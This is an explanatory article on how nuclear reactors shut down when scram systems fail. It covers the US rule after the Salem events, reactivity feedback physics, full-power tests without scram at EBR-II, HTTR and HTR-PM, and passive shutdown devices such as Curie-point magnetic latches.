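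| Reactor | Additional way to insert the rods | Other equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | None | Separate circuits that start auxiliary feedwater and trip the turbine |
| Combustion Engineering, Babcock & Wilcox | A different scram system that cuts the power to the rods | The same as for Westinghouse |
| Boiling water reactors | Separate signals and valves that release the air holding the scram valves shut | A system that injects neutron-absorbing boron, and an automatic trip of the recirculation pumps |

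Auxiliary feedwater refills the steam generators, and tripping the turbine makes the water already in them last longer. In a boiling water reactor, stopping the recirculation pumps lowers the power while the operators try to insert the control rods. The rule requires the additional systems to be independent of the normal trip system from the sensor output onward, so they can share its sensors.

Westinghouse plants, the type that had failed at Salem, were thus the only ones not required to have another way to insert the rods. The NRC considered the requirement separately and decided against it in December 1984. These plants generally have more capacity to relieve high pressure. The NRC also expected that a failed scram would push the pressure too high during only a small part of each fuel cycle, compared with up to half the cycle for the other two makes. Westinghouse plants did get the automatic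 shunt trip, but it opens the same breakers, so it can't help if a breaker jams.

### Does a second system fix bad maintenance?

When the subcommittee met the NRC task force in May 1983, the task force was still recommending that Westinghouse plants have a diverse scram system, meaning a second one that works differently from the first. Kerr asked, "How does this fix match the problem?" He pointed out that the task force had blamed poor maintenance and management, but its main remedy was more equipment.

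Mattson answered that the new equipment would deal with one part of the problem. Without an automatic shunt trip, the Westinghouse design depended on two breakers of the same kind, and a single cause could disable both. Other measures would address maintenance and management.

The Salem events give Mattson's answer some support. The shunt coils were in the same neglected breakers as the undervoltage attachments, yet the manual trip worked both times, so a different mechanism can survive neglect that disables the first. But Kerr's objection still has force, because a second system also needs maintenance, and an owner who neglects one may neglect both. A backup also can't protect against failures in parts it shares with the original system. The extra air valves that the rule requires would not have helped at Browns Ferry, where the scram valves had already opened and the water had nowhere to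 go. Boron injection would have helped, because it doesn't use the rods.

The meeting also discussed one option before the NRC staff, which was to have operators trip the reactor by hand whenever they saw that a scram was due, without first checking whether the automatic system had acted. E. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, warned that this would conceal failures of the automatic system, as a manual trip had on 22 February. William Kennedy of the NRC replied that operators should not try to diagnose a fault with the reactor still at power. If operators are to act first, the review before restart is essential for finding any failure of the automatic system.

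### The record since 1984

The NRC's 2003 assessment, which covers events up to about 1999, found no complete failure of a US scram system since the rule. Automatic scrams fell from about 4 per reactor per year in 1983 to 0.5 from 1997 onward. With an eighth as many scrams, the expected number of failures is also an eighth as large, even if the equipment is no more reliable. The NRC had recommended this reduction but not required it, and judged that it lowered the risk more than the equipment added to limit the effects of a failed scram.

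The NRC expected to need many more years of operating data to narrow the uncertainty in the failure rates. Breaker problems also continued, and by 1998 the agency had issued more than 60 notices about various kinds of circuit breakers. Its inspections at eight sites that year found that maintenance programs were generally adequate, though some needed attention.

Some control rods also began to go in slowly, or not all the way, because plants were keeping fuel in the core for longer and some fuel assemblies became distorted. At Three Mile Island in 1997, deposits in the drive mechanisms slowed 8 of 61 rods, and 4 of those missed the plant's time limit. Too few rods were affected in these cases to prevent a shutdown, but nobody had considered fuel distortion when the NRC wrote the rule. A second set of breakers or a second trip signal would not free a rod stuck in its channel.

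## How can a reactor's own physics lower its power?

A reactor's power may fall even if the control rods stay out, because the core's reactivity depends on its temperature. In most designs, heating the core lowers its reactivity, which limits a rise in power. This effect, called negative reactivity feedback, needs no signal or power supply, and a controller cannot switch it off. In the US, General Design Criterion 11 requires power reactors to be designed so that fast-acting feedback tends to counter a rapid rise in reactivity.

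### Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons

Most of the uranium in reactor fuel is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons but rarely splits. It absorbs them especially strongly at certain neutron energies, called resonances. As the fuel heats up, its nuclei vibrate faster, and their motion towards or away from a neutron can let them absorb it even if its energy would otherwise be slightly too high or too low. Each resonance therefore covers a wider range of energies, an effect called Doppler broadening.

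Broadening also lowers the peak of each resonance, but this makes little difference because the fuel still absorbs almost every neutron that enters it with an energy near the peak. Broadening therefore increases total absorption, which leaves fewer neutrons to cause fission.

Doppler feedback acts almost immediately, because fission heats the fuel directly. This makes it the main natural brake on a very fast rise in power. It weakens as the fuel gets hotter, however. Argonne National Laboratory's *Net Reactivity*, part of the manual for a program that simulates fast reactors, gives this approximation:

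change in reactivity = α × ln(T / T₀)

Here T₀ and T are the initial and final fuel temperatures in kelvin (K), and α is a negative constant. Heating the fuel from 600 to 1,200 K has the same effect as heating it from 1,200 to 2,400 K.

### Hotter water slows fewer neutrons

In water-cooled reactors, slow neutrons cause most of the fissions. Neutrons slow down by bouncing off hydrogen nuclei in the water, so the water is a "moderator" as well as a coolant. Hotter water is less dense, so neutrons collide with it less often and stay fast for longer. More of them then leak out or are absorbed by uranium-238, so fewer cause fissions.

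Less dense water also absorbs fewer neutrons, which raises reactivity. Designers usually keep this effect smaller than the first by using slightly less water than would give the highest reactivity, as the online guide *Appendix 1 Fast Spectrum Reactor Neutronic Considerations* notes. Pressurized water reactors also have boron dissolved in the water to absorb neutrons, and heating the water makes the boron less dense too. Early in a fuel cycle, when there is a lot of boron, the net feedback from the water can be close to zero.

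In a boiling water reactor, extra heat makes more steam bubbles, which lower the water's density far more than warming alone does. The thinner water slows fewer neutrons, which reduces reactivity. The effect was reversed at Chernobyl, where graphite did most of the moderating and the water mainly absorbed neutrons, so more steam raised reactivity.

A fast reactor has no moderator, and fast neutrons sustain its chain reaction. Liquid sodium, the usual coolant, still slows them slightly. When the sodium gets hotter and less dense, it slows them less, and plutonium yields more new neutrons for each one it absorbs. More neutrons also escape from the core, which lowers the power, but the net effect is usually to raise it.

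### A hotter core leaks more neutrons

Heat also makes the core expand, which lets more neutrons escape. This matters much more in fast reactors, where neutrons travel further between collisions. About 23% of neutrons leak from one sodium-cooled core, compared with 3.5% from a pressurized water reactor (Hill, *Fast Reactor Physics*, 2019).

The fuel sits in long, upright bundles called assemblies. A steel grid plate holds their lower ends, and pads keep them apart above the core. The plate expands when the incoming sodium gets hotter, and the pads expand when the outgoing sodium gets hotter, so the assemblies spread apart. Neutrons heading for the top or bottom of the core then have less material in their way, and more of them escape. By Hill's figures, making the core 1% wider lowers reactivity by about $2.

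The fuel also grows longer as it heats, which increases neutron leakage through the sides. This growth moves the fuel towards the control rods above, which has the same effect as inserting them slightly. By Hill's figures, a 1% increase in fuel length has an effect of about 36 cents of reactivity.

The table compares these effects. The values for fast reactors come from Hill and cover three designs that produce between 250 and 3,500 MW of heat. The values for water-cooled reactors are rounded and vary with the design and the age of the fuel.

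| Feedback | Reactor type | How fast it acts | Change in reactivity per 1°C of heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppler | Water-cooled | Almost immediately | about −0.3 to −0.6 cents |
| Doppler | Fast | Almost immediately | −0.10 to −0.13 cents |
| Water density | Pressurized water | Seconds, as heat reaches the water | from near 0 to about −10 cents |
| Steam bubbles | Boiling water | Seconds | roughly −20 cents for each extra 1% of steam by volume |
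| Sodium density | Fast | Seconds | +0.03 to +0.18 cents |
| Longer fuel | Fast | Almost immediately | −0.05 to −0.07 cents |
| Wider core | Fast | Seconds to minutes, as the steel heats | −0.21 to −0.43 cents |

If every part of a fast core warmed by 1°C, these effects would add up to −0.55 cents of reactivity in the smallest of Hill's designs and −0.23 cents in the largest. As reactors get bigger, the effect of core expansion weakens and the positive effect of the sodium grows.

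Expansion is also the hardest effect to predict, because assemblies can bend as well as spread. In the 1955 accident at Experimental Breeder Reactor I in Idaho, fuel bowed inward as the power rose, which raised the reactivity further. About 40% of the core melted, according to *Fuel form*, from the same online guide. Nguyen's *Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF) Feedback Reactivity Components* describes 1986 tests that for the first time measured bowing at that reactor separately from the other kinds of expansion. Because prediction remains difficult, Fuchita, Fujimura and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety Enhanced Core Concept for Metal-Fuel Sodium-Cooled Fast Reactors*, designed a core whose safety case counts only on the expansion of the grid plate when heat removal fails, not on the general widening of the core.

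### Adding the effects together

For a slow change in a fast reactor, engineers can group all these effects into one equation:

change in reactivity = A × (P − 1) + B × (P/F − 1) + C × ΔT + E

- P is the power and F is the coolant flow, each as a fraction of its full value.
- A covers effects that depend on power alone, mainly because the fuel is hotter than the coolant around it.
- B covers effects that depend on power divided by flow. This ratio sets how much the coolant heats up on its way through the core.
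- C is the effect of each degree of change in the temperature of the coolant entering the core, and ΔT is that change.
- E is external reactivity, which comes from outside the feedbacks, usually from moving a control rod.

A, B and C are normally negative. The equation is called quasi-static because it assumes the reactor passes through a series of near-steady states. In a steady state the reactivity is zero, so the terms must add up to zero.

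Chang, Mohr and colleagues left E out of this equation in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II* because they planned to lock the control rods in place. EBR-II (Experimental Breeder Reactor II) was a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho with metal fuel and a design power of 62.5 MW of heat. They proposed to run it between 40% and 100% power by changing only the coolant flow and temperatures. They estimated that A was between a tenth and a quarter of B. If A is 0.15 times B, for example, halving the flow lowers the power to about 53%.

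### When the heat has nowhere to go

EBR-II's core sat in a large pool of sodium, and a second sodium loop carried heat from the pool to the steam generators. If that loop stopped, the pool would warm and hotter sodium would enter the core. The equation predicts how much hotter the sodium must get before fission power reaches zero.

The pumps in the pool keep running, so F stays at 1. The rods don't move, so E is zero. Setting P to zero gives:

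0 = −A − B + C × ΔT, so ΔT = (A + B) / C

The size of A + B is called the power reactivity decrement. It is the reactivity that the feedbacks take away as the reactor goes from zero to full power, and it returns when the power falls again. Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987), in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, put it at $0.30, and C at −$0.004 per °F:

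ΔT = $0.30 / ($0.004 per °F) = 75°F, or 42°C

The same paper gives C as 0.0022 dollars per °C, which is a conversion error. A Celsius degree is 1.8 times as large as a Fahrenheit degree, so the coefficient should be about $0.0072 per °C. The printed Celsius value would make the rise 136°C. Chang and colleagues used about $0.007 per °C and a decrement of $0.275, which give a rise of 39°C. When operators stopped the second loop at full power in 1986, fission power approached zero with the incoming sodium about 45°C hotter than at the start.

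This kind of shutdown is gradual. In a simulation by Fuchita and colleagues of a design producing 840 MW of heat, power stayed at 100% for about 50 seconds, until the warmer sodium reached the core. The grid plate then expanded, and power fell to the level of decay heat in about 10 minutes.

### Why strong Doppler feedback can do harm

If the pumps stop instead, the sodium spends longer in the core and gets hotter, which makes the B term more negative and lowers the power. But the fuel then cools, and Doppler feedback works in reverse because cooler uranium-238 absorbs fewer neutrons. This raises reactivity and partly cancels the B term, so the sodium has to stay hotter to compensate.

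The equation shows how much hotter. With the incoming sodium at a constant temperature and the rods fixed, setting the remaining terms to zero gives:

P/F = 1 + (A/B) × (1 − P)

As P approaches zero, P/F approaches 1 + A/B. Suppose sodium enters a core at 360°C and normally leaves at 510°C, a rise of 150°C. If A is 0.15 times B, the final rise is 1.15 times as large, and the sodium leaves at about 532°C. If A is twice B, the rise triples and the sodium leaves at 810°C. Sodium boils at about 890°C, and the hottest parts of the core would be well above the average.

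A is small in metal fuel and large in oxide fuel, mainly because metal conducts heat much better. At the same power per metre of fuel pin, the centre of the metal fuel reaches about 790°C and the centre of the oxide about 2,090°C (Wigeland and Cahalan, *Fast Reactor Fuel Type and Reactor Safety Performance*, 2009). Oxide fuel therefore cools much more when the power falls.

Hill estimates that reducing the power adds back about $1.50 of reactivity with oxide fuel and $0.30 with metal. Doppler feedback explains much of the difference. Hill gives α as −0.005 for oxide and −0.003 for metal. If the average fuel temperature falls to 750 K, from 1,500 K in oxide and 850 K in metal, and the delayed-neutron fraction is 0.0033, Doppler feedback adds back about $1.05 in the oxide and $0.11 in the metal.

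Wade and Fujita (1989) found that a fast reactor can shut itself down well in such accidents if the ratios between its power, flow and inlet-temperature coefficients meet a few simple conditions. Engineers can check whether a core meets these conditions by slightly changing the flow or temperature in a running reactor and measuring the coefficients.

Much of the case for metal fuel comes from Argonne, which developed it and ran EBR-II. One drawback of metal is that it melts at a much lower temperature than oxide, so by Wigeland and Cahalan's figures both fuels run at about 80% of their melting points, measured from absolute zero. Another is that it can form an alloy with its steel cladding that melts at a lower temperature than either does separately. For accidents more likely than about one in a million per reactor per year, Wigeland and Cahalan found no substantial difference in safety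 between the two fuels, as long as designers compensate for oxide's properties, for example by using more and thinner fuel pins, which run cooler. For rarer accidents in which the core melts, they judged metal fuel clearly better, because it tends to flow out of the core instead of blocking the coolant channels.

### What negative feedback cannot do

**The same physics raises the power when a core cools.** In EBR-II at constant flow, sodium entering 10°C colder would add about 7 cents of reactivity. By Chang and colleagues' figures, the power would then rise by about 25% of its full value. This response is useful when the turbine needs more steam, but a fault can also trigger it. The most severe controller failure they examined drove the second sodium loop too fast, which would draw too much heat from the pool. The reactor could become too hot if this failure began at low power and low flow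 and a temperature scram also failed. They considered this combination very unlikely, and expected it to develop slowly enough for operators to intervene.

**These effects bring the reactor to a stable temperature but don't keep it shut down.** Sofu (2019), in *Fast Reactor Safety*, describes the power settling to match the heat the plant can still remove. The final temperature must then be low enough that the steel doesn't slowly deform under load. In the heat-sink example, fission stops only because the incoming sodium is 42°C hotter than usual. If someone restored normal cooling with the rods still out, and the sodium returned to its original temperature, the equation would balance only at full power. Keeping the reactor subcritical when it's cold still requires adding a neutron absorber or removing fuel.

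**Feedback does not remove decay heat.** Like the control rods, it acts only on fission. In Fuchita and colleagues' simulation, the sodium peaked at about 650°C and began to cool because a separate system was removing heat through the reactor vessel wall.

**Withdrawing a control rod can raise power despite the feedbacks.** At full flow and a constant inlet temperature, withdrawing a rod enough to add 30 cents would double EBR-II's power before the feedbacks balanced the added reactivity. Metal fuel's small decrement helps when cooling fails but is a disadvantage when a rod is withdrawn. With a decrement of $1.50, the same 30 cents would raise the power by only 20%. Planchon and colleagues considered the risk from rod withdrawal serious enough that, during the tests without scram, they disconnected the motors that could pull the rods out but left the scram able to push them in.

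Metal-fuelled cores can partly avoid the problem because they often lose less reactivity as the fuel burns, so the rods need to hold back less at the start of a fuel cycle. Sofu notes that withdrawing a rod typically adds less reactivity than in an oxide core. Designers can also fit mechanical stops. Fuchita and colleagues used stops that limit a withdrawal to 20 cents of reactivity, and added a device that releases the backup rods when the sodium gets too hot. In their simulated accident, which added 3 cents of reactivity per second, the device acted after about 30 seconds. Without it, the fuel pins would have begun to fail at about 42 seconds, when the power passed 2.2 times its normal level.

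## What happened when reactors were tested without scram or forced cooling?

The equations above predict that some reactors will shut themselves down when their cooling fails. Engineers have checked this on real reactors by stopping the coolant, preventing a scram, or both. In each of the tests below, the reactor settled at a safe temperature. But the staff always left some protections working, and what each test proves depends on which protections those were.

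### Early tests in Germany, France and China

AVR was a 46 MW helium-cooled German reactor with its fuel inside graphite balls called pebbles. Its operators simulated a sudden loss of coolant at full power. Pohl, Wimmers and Cleveland (1991) described AVR as the only nuclear power plant that anyone had deliberately put through such conditions without emergency cooling. The core warmed at first and then slowly cooled as heat escaped through the surrounding structure.

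The AVR's operators simulated decay heat instead of using heat left over from a full-power run. Kruger and Cleveland (1989), in *Loss-of-Coolant Accident Experiment at the AVR Gas-Cooled Reactor*, explain that the test was meant to reproduce conditions after a rapid coolant leak. Temperatures inside a pebble-bed core are hard to measure. Moormann points out in *A safety re-evaluation of the AVR pebble bed reactor operation* that the pebbles move through the core continuously, so engineers can't simply fix thermometers among them and have to rely partly on calculation.

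Rapsodie, a French sodium-cooled fast reactor with oxide fuel, was tested without scram in 1983, shortly before it closed. The staff stopped the pumps at about half power and did not insert the control rods, and fission died away as the core heated up. Starting at half power made the test milder, especially for oxide fuel, which adds back more reactivity as it cools.

At HTR-10, a 10 MW pebble-bed reactor near Beijing, engineers twice withdrew a control rod while preventing a scram. Power rose fast enough to trigger the protection system after 20 seconds in one test and 12 seconds in the other. The rods could not go in, but the same signal stopped the circulator, the fan that drives helium through the core. With less cooling, the core heated up, and negative feedback reduced the power. The response was not entirely passive, because an automatic system had stopped the circulator.

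### How EBR-II's staff prepared to lose the pumps

The most thorough series of tests took place at EBR-II, the worked example in the previous section. Its staff began studying natural circulation in 1974 and ran the best-known tests 12 years later.

On 20 June 1984, with the EBR-II reactor at full power, the staff scrammed it and cut the power to all the sodium pumps at the same time. Natural circulation alone then kept temperatures acceptable, according to *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests* (Sumner and Wei, 2012). But the staff had run the reactor at full power for less than two hours beforehand, to limit the decay heat. By the Way–Wigner formula, decay heat 15 minutes after shutdown is about 0.6% of full power following a two-hour run, compared with 1.4% following a year's run. The fuel's earlier use would have added something to the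 0.6%.

The staff then ran 19 tests in which they stopped the pumps without a scram, starting in May 1985. Planchon and colleagues give the conditions and the peak temperatures they predicted for the cladding, the steel tube around the fuel:

| Test numbers | Starting power | Time for the main pumps to stop | Predicted peak cladding temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–32 | 16.7% | 19 or 85 seconds | 613–679°C |
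| 33–36 | 50% | 300 seconds | 585–625°C |
| 37 | 100% | 600 seconds | 604°C |
| 38 and 39 | 100% | 300 seconds | 652°C and 672°C |
| 40–42 | 50% | 95 or 200 seconds | 622–676°C |
| 43 | 70% | 95 seconds | 713°C |
| 44 | 90% | 95 seconds | 774°C |
| 45 | 100% | 95 seconds | 802°C |

These temperatures are predictions for the hottest assembly, with an allowance for uncertainty, not measurements. The first six are high for such low power because the staff had also reduced the flow to 19%. This made the ratio of power to flow about 0.88, so the sodium left the core nearly as hot as at full power.

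At full power, the peak temperature depends heavily on how long the pumps take to stop. A gradual slowdown gives the core time to expand, so the power falls along with the coolant flow instead of remaining high after the flow is gone. Lengthening the slowdown from 95 to 300 seconds lowers the predicted peak from 802°C to 672°C.

EBR-II's normal cladding limit for a foreseeable upset was 715°C, and tests 44 and 45 would exceed it. The staff therefore heated fuel samples in furnaces to work out new limits on how long the fuel could withstand higher temperatures. They then held one special assembly at high temperature in the reactor until its cladding broke. The assembly lasted long enough to show that the new limits were cautious, and the break released some gas but did no further harm.

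They also changed the plant itself:

- They bypassed the normal scrams for low flow and for hot sodium leaving an assembly.
- They added a special over-temperature scram with two-out-of-four logic, which used thermometers in an instrumented assembly.
- They modified the pump drives so that each pump stayed connected to its motor-generator set after the power went off. The momentum of the heavy spinning machinery then kept the pumps turning for about 95 seconds.
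- For the blackout tests, they programmed a computer to drop a control rod if the pumps slowed down too fast.
- They disconnected the rod drive motors, as mentioned earlier.

Sumner and Wei describe the plant protection system as disabled during the 1986 test, but the special scram could still have inserted the rods. The staff had good reason to keep it, because their calculations showed that if the pumps stopped much faster than planned in one of the higher-power tests, feedback alone would not keep temperatures within limits. Passive shutdown at EBR-II therefore depended on heavy rotating machinery and on the physics of the core. Planchon and colleagues add that the tests would have been impossible with the old pump controllers.

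### The two tests of 3 April 1986

Specialists from several countries watched the final tests at the plant. The reactor was at 60 MW, which the staff treated as full power. The staff switched off the main pumps and the pump in the second sodium loop to simulate a station blackout (the loss of all alternating-current power).

Chang and colleagues reported that core temperatures rose substantially, peaked after about 90 seconds, and then fell to much lower values as fission died away. The temperatures measured near the top of the instrumented assembly agreed well with the central prediction for that assembly. The 802°C figure was higher because it applied to the hottest fuel pin in a different assembly, with the uncertainties added. Planchon and colleagues reported no damage to the core or the plant.

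During the blackout test, a battery kept a small auxiliary pump running, so some forced flow remained. Staff turned that pump off for test 39, but a controller slowed the main pumps over 300 seconds to imitate the heavier pumps a future plant might have. No full-power test without scram combined the main pumps' own 95-second slowdown with the loss of the auxiliary pump.

In the second test that day, the staff left the main pumps running and blocked the route by which heat left the sodium pool. They stopped the pump in the second loop and reversed its voltage, so that natural circulation could not keep the loop flowing. They also prevented the shutdown coolers, which would normally remove heat from the pool, from opening automatically.

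This test needed much less preparation. The normal scrams stayed active and did not interfere, because the power fell as the incoming sodium warmed. By the end, the incoming sodium was 45°C warmer. The sodium leaving the core cooled and never rose above its starting temperature.

The pool could absorb the heat because it held about 340 cubic metres of sodium, which takes roughly 370 megajoules to warm by 1°C. Without cooling, decay heat at 1% of full power would warm the sodium by about 6°C an hour, which would leave many hours to restore cooling.

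Planchon and colleagues concluded that designers could make a sodium-cooled reactor "inherently safe for severe undercooling accidents". They also argued that engineers could check a new reactor without such dramatic tests, because small changes in flow and temperature at EBR-II, combined with simple calculations, had predicted the full-power results well. The EBR-II results are strong evidence for a small reactor with metal fuel. For larger plants, Planchon and colleagues relied on calculations, and Hill's figures showed that the negative feedback from core expansion is weaker in bigger reactors.

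### HTTR: full power, no rods and a return to criticality

The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) runs the High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR), which produces 30 MW of heat and is also cooled by helium. Its fuel sits in graphite blocks that warm up slowly, and ceramic coatings around each tiny fuel particle hold in the fission products.

Between 2002 and 2006, JAEA staff withdrew the central pair of control rods by 20, 30 or 40 millimetres at 80% power while the other rods stayed still. Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR*, report that the power rose, peaked and settled without any automatic control. Withdrawing the rods at 5 millimetres per second gave a higher peak than at 1 millimetre per second, because the graphite took time to warm up and reduce the reactivity. The final power depended on how far the rods had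 moved, not how fast. Feedback limited the rise, but the power always settled above its starting level.

Later tests stopped the helium. NEA's *LOFC*, a project summary from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, lists three of them, each without a scram:

- In December 2010, JAEA stopped all the circulators at 9 MW and left the vessel cooling on. This system consists of water-cooled panels around the reactor vessel.
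- In January 2022, it repeated the test at 9 MW with the vessel cooling off.
- In March 2024, it stopped the circulators at 30 MW, which is full power, with the vessel cooling on.

JAEA (2012) attributed the result of the first test to the graphite's large heat capacity. The graphite absorbed heat from the fuel in the short term, and some of the decay heat then passed through the vessel wall and radiated away.

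For the full-power test, the staff switched the reactor to a special operating mode that locked the control rods in position and prevented anyone from restarting the circulators. The mode also raised the helium temperature at which the reactor would scram and delayed two loss-of-flow scrams by 17 hours. The operators could still scram the reactor by hand.

When the circulators stopped, the core warmed and the power fell below 1% in about 13 minutes. It stayed there for many hours, but about 14 hours after the start, the reactor became critical again without anyone moving the rods. The power climbed to about 2.5% and then settled at about 1.2%, or 0.36 MW. The staff ended the test with a manual scram at 16.5 hours.

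JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) gives two reasons for the return to criticality. The core had cooled, which raised its reactivity, and some of the neutron-absorbing xenon had decayed. Feedback alone can't keep a cooling core shut down, as explained in the previous section. In HTTR this was harmless because the power settled at a level the vessel cooling could handle. The cooling panels removed about 0.7 MW, while fission produced 0.36 MW and decay heat contributed up to about 0.15 MW, according to the Way–Wigner formula.

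Calculations before the test had predicted that the reactor would return to criticality and roughly when, but with a final power of 1% or less. The vessel's outer surface stayed below its starting temperature throughout the test, and well below its 440°C limit. The staff did not measure the fuel temperature directly, but JAEA estimated that it was about 800°C once the power had settled, compared with a design limit of 1,600°C.

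JAEA's *Success of Safety Demonstration Test in HTTR* (2024) presented the result as showing that reactors of this type do not melt down. The test supports a narrower claim, because the vessel cooling stayed on and the staff limited the test to 17 hours so that the fuel would stay within its normal temperature range. They expected decay heat to slowly warm the core after that, but calculated that the core would stay below 1,600°C. JAEA has tested the reactor without vessel cooling only at 9 MW.

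Computer models have to fill that gap, so it matters whether they reproduce the measurements. The NEA has extended its project to March 2027 so that participants can compare their models with data from one of the tests. *NEA HTTR LOFC Project Test#3 Benchmark Results* (Kile, Balestra and Strydom, 2024), from Idaho National Laboratory, covers the 9 MW test with the vessel cooling switched off.

### HTR-PM: a commercial plant, but with a scram

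HTR-PM, in China's Shandong province, has two pebble-bed reactors that drive one turbine. In August and September 2023, engineers from Tsinghua University tested each reactor in turn while it was producing 200 MW of heat. They cut the power to the helium circulator and the pump that supplies water to the steam generator.

The engineers tracked the temperatures for 50 hours. Duckett reports in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* that they peaked early at about 900°C, well below the 1,620°C limit for the fuel particles. The temperature then dropped and levelled off. Heat left the core by conduction, radiation and natural circulation, and passed to a cooling system outside the reactor vessel.

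*Testing the feasibility of multi-module HTR NPP* (Dong, 2025), an article from the Tsinghua institute that ran the tests, calls them the first confirmation that "commercial-scale inherently safe nuclear reactors" exist. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, from the German nuclear safety organization GRS, disputes that description because cutting the power triggered a scram, which inserted the shutdown rods. The tests showed that a commercial reactor could lose its decay heat passively, which EBR-II and HTTR had shown only at much smaller sizes. They did not show that the reactor could shut down without its rods, although feedback helped to lower the power.

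GRS also repeats the IAEA's advice against calling a whole reactor inherently safe. GRS accepts that the design should make a core melt physically impossible, but lists hazards that the tests did not cover. The water in the steam generators is at higher pressure than the helium, so a leak could let water or steam into the core, where it would raise the reactivity and corrode the graphite. Air could also damage the core, although a large early inflow would require two leaks at once. The helium stayed in the reactor throughout the tests, and the engineers controlled its pressure to protect the equipment.

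Passive cooling of this kind limits the size of a reactor, because decay heat grows with the volume of the core, which increases faster than the surface through which the heat escapes. Dong says designers usually keep pebble-bed modules to about 200 MW of heat, so it would take 15 of them to match a 3,000 MW reactor. HTR-PM also produces about a thirtieth as much power per cubic metre of core as a typical pressurized water reactor. In Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, the Tsinghua researchers estimate that HTR-PM's electricity costs about 20% more than electricity from pressurized water reactors, though they expect mass production to reduce the difference.

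### What each test left working

The tests differ most in what the staff left available:

| Test | What the staff stopped or blocked | What still worked, or made the test milder |
|---|---|---|
| AVR, simulated loss of coolant | Normal coolant and emergency cooling | Decay heat was simulated |
| Rapsodie, 1983 | Pumps and scram | Start at about half power |
| HTR-10, rod withdrawal | Insertion of the rods | Protection system, which stopped the circulator |
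| EBR-II, June 1984 | All sodium pumps | Scram; less than two hours at full power beforehand |
| EBR-II, test 39 | Auxiliary pump, normal loss-of-flow scrams, rod motors | Controlled 300-second slowdown of the main pumps; special over-temperature scram |
| EBR-II, April 1986, loss of flow | Main pumps, second sodium loop, normal loss-of-flow scrams, rod motors | Battery-powered auxiliary pump; special over-temperature scram |
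| EBR-II, April 1986, loss of heat sink | Second sodium loop, automatic start of the shutdown coolers | Main pumps and normal scrams |
| HTTR, January 2022 | Circulators, scram, vessel cooling | Start at 30% power |
| HTTR, March 2024 | Circulators, rod movement, loss-of-flow scrams for 17 hours | Vessel cooling and manual scram |
| HTR-PM, 2023 | Circulator, feedwater pump, heat removal through the steam generator | Scram, control of helium pressure, cooling system outside the vessel |

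## Can a shutdown device trigger itself without a signal?

Feedback alone leaves a reactor hot and able to restart as it cools, while an ordinary scram depends on sensors, logic circuits and breakers. Some designers of sodium-cooled fast reactors have explored an intermediate option, using devices that put a neutron absorber into the core, or let more neutrons escape from it, when the sodium gets too hot or stops flowing. The heat or loss of flow triggers the device directly, so nothing has to detect the problem and send a signal.

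The IAEA's *Passive Shutdown Systems for Fast Neutron Reactors* (2020) counts more than 200 proposals for such devices. It also explains that if the ordinary scram systems fail about once in a million demands and the target is for both to fail only once in 100 million, the extra device only has to work 99 times out of 100. This calculation assumes that the two don't fail from the same cause, but many of these devices drop the same kind of solid rod as an ordinary scram.

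### Magnets that lose their grip when hot

A magnetic alloy loses its magnetism above a certain temperature, called its Curie point. In the Japan Sodium Cooled Fast Reactor (JSFR), a large design that nobody has built, the electromagnets that hold up the backup control rods contain such an alloy. If sodium leaving the core heats the alloy to about 660°C, the magnet can no longer support its rod, and the rod falls. Cutting the current still releases the rod in the usual way.

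The latch has to act quickly because the JSFR's core could start to break up within 10 to 20 seconds if all the pumps stop and the rods stay out. In a simulation of this accident, four rods came loose after 11.9 seconds and a fifth after 13.3 seconds. Each then took about 1.5 seconds to get 85% of the way in. The delay before release included the time the hot sodium took to reach the magnet and the time the alloy took to warm up. The sodium peaked at 969°C, which met the design's safety criteria. The IAEA reports that the latch prevented widespread boiling, but a few more seconds of delay could have mattered.

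Engineers at the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Center in Germany shortened the delay by putting the alloy in a small switch, which heats up faster than a whole latch. A magnet in the switch holds up a weight that completes the circuit to the rod's electromagnet. At 600°C the magnetic force drops from 1.4 newtons to 0.3, which is too little to hold the 0.7-newton weight, so the weight falls and breaks the circuit. The engineers estimated that the rod would start to drop less than two seconds after the sodium passed the limit.

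An extra coil in the switch can make the weight fall for a test and then lift it again. But if a fault left that coil switched on, it could hold the weight up during an accident. The engineers therefore powered the coil through a capacitor and a resistor, so it can receive a short pulse but almost no steady current. Eight of these switches worked throughout a trial in KNK-II, a reactor at Karlsruhe, and their switching temperatures varied by no more than about 4°C.

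Japanese engineers have mostly tested parts of the process separately. *Demonstration of Control Rod Holding Stability of the Self Actuated Shutdown System* (Takamatsu, Sekine and colleagues, 2007) describes work at Joyo, an experimental fast reactor, on whether the magnet holds its rod during normal running, since a latch that lets go too easily would cause spurious shutdowns. *Study on performance evaluation of Self-Actuated Shutdown System (SASS)* (Shimada, Kameyama and colleagues, 2023) reports a demonstration test in liquid sodium. In 2024 JAEA published measurements of water flowing between the magnet's fins, which carry heat to the alloy. The water slowed as it moved along the fins. Such measurements help engineers check the calculated delay, which determines whether the latch acts in time.

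A patent published by the European Patent Office describes how the drive can reset the latch by lowering the magnet's coils to the fallen rod, gripping the rod again and raising both. The latch can fail if the magnet and rod stick together, magnetic particles from the sodium collect in the gap between them, or the alloy's Curie point shifts over time.

The JSFR's designers concluded that they didn't need to consider a common-cause failure of the active and passive systems, because the latch works without a signal from the protection system. That is reasonable for the trigger but not for the rods, which can still jam if the core distorts. The designers gave the rods flexible joints to make jamming less likely.

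ATHENa, a device developed for the European Fast Reactor, deals with jamming more directly. It is a sodium-filled container in the rod's drive shaft. As the sodium heats up and expands, it first unlatches the rod and then, if the rod is stuck, pushes it up to 200 millimetres into the core. The initial force is about 10,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a tonne. The device is fail-safe against leaks, because a leak in the container would also release the rod. Engineers built and tested a prototype, but the European design did not include the device.

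### Rods that float on the coolant

Sodium flowing upward can hold an absorber rod above the core, and the rod falls into it when the flow drops. BN-800, a Russian power reactor that reached full power in 2016, has such rods in addition to its normal scram systems, and they fall when the flow drops below about half its normal value.

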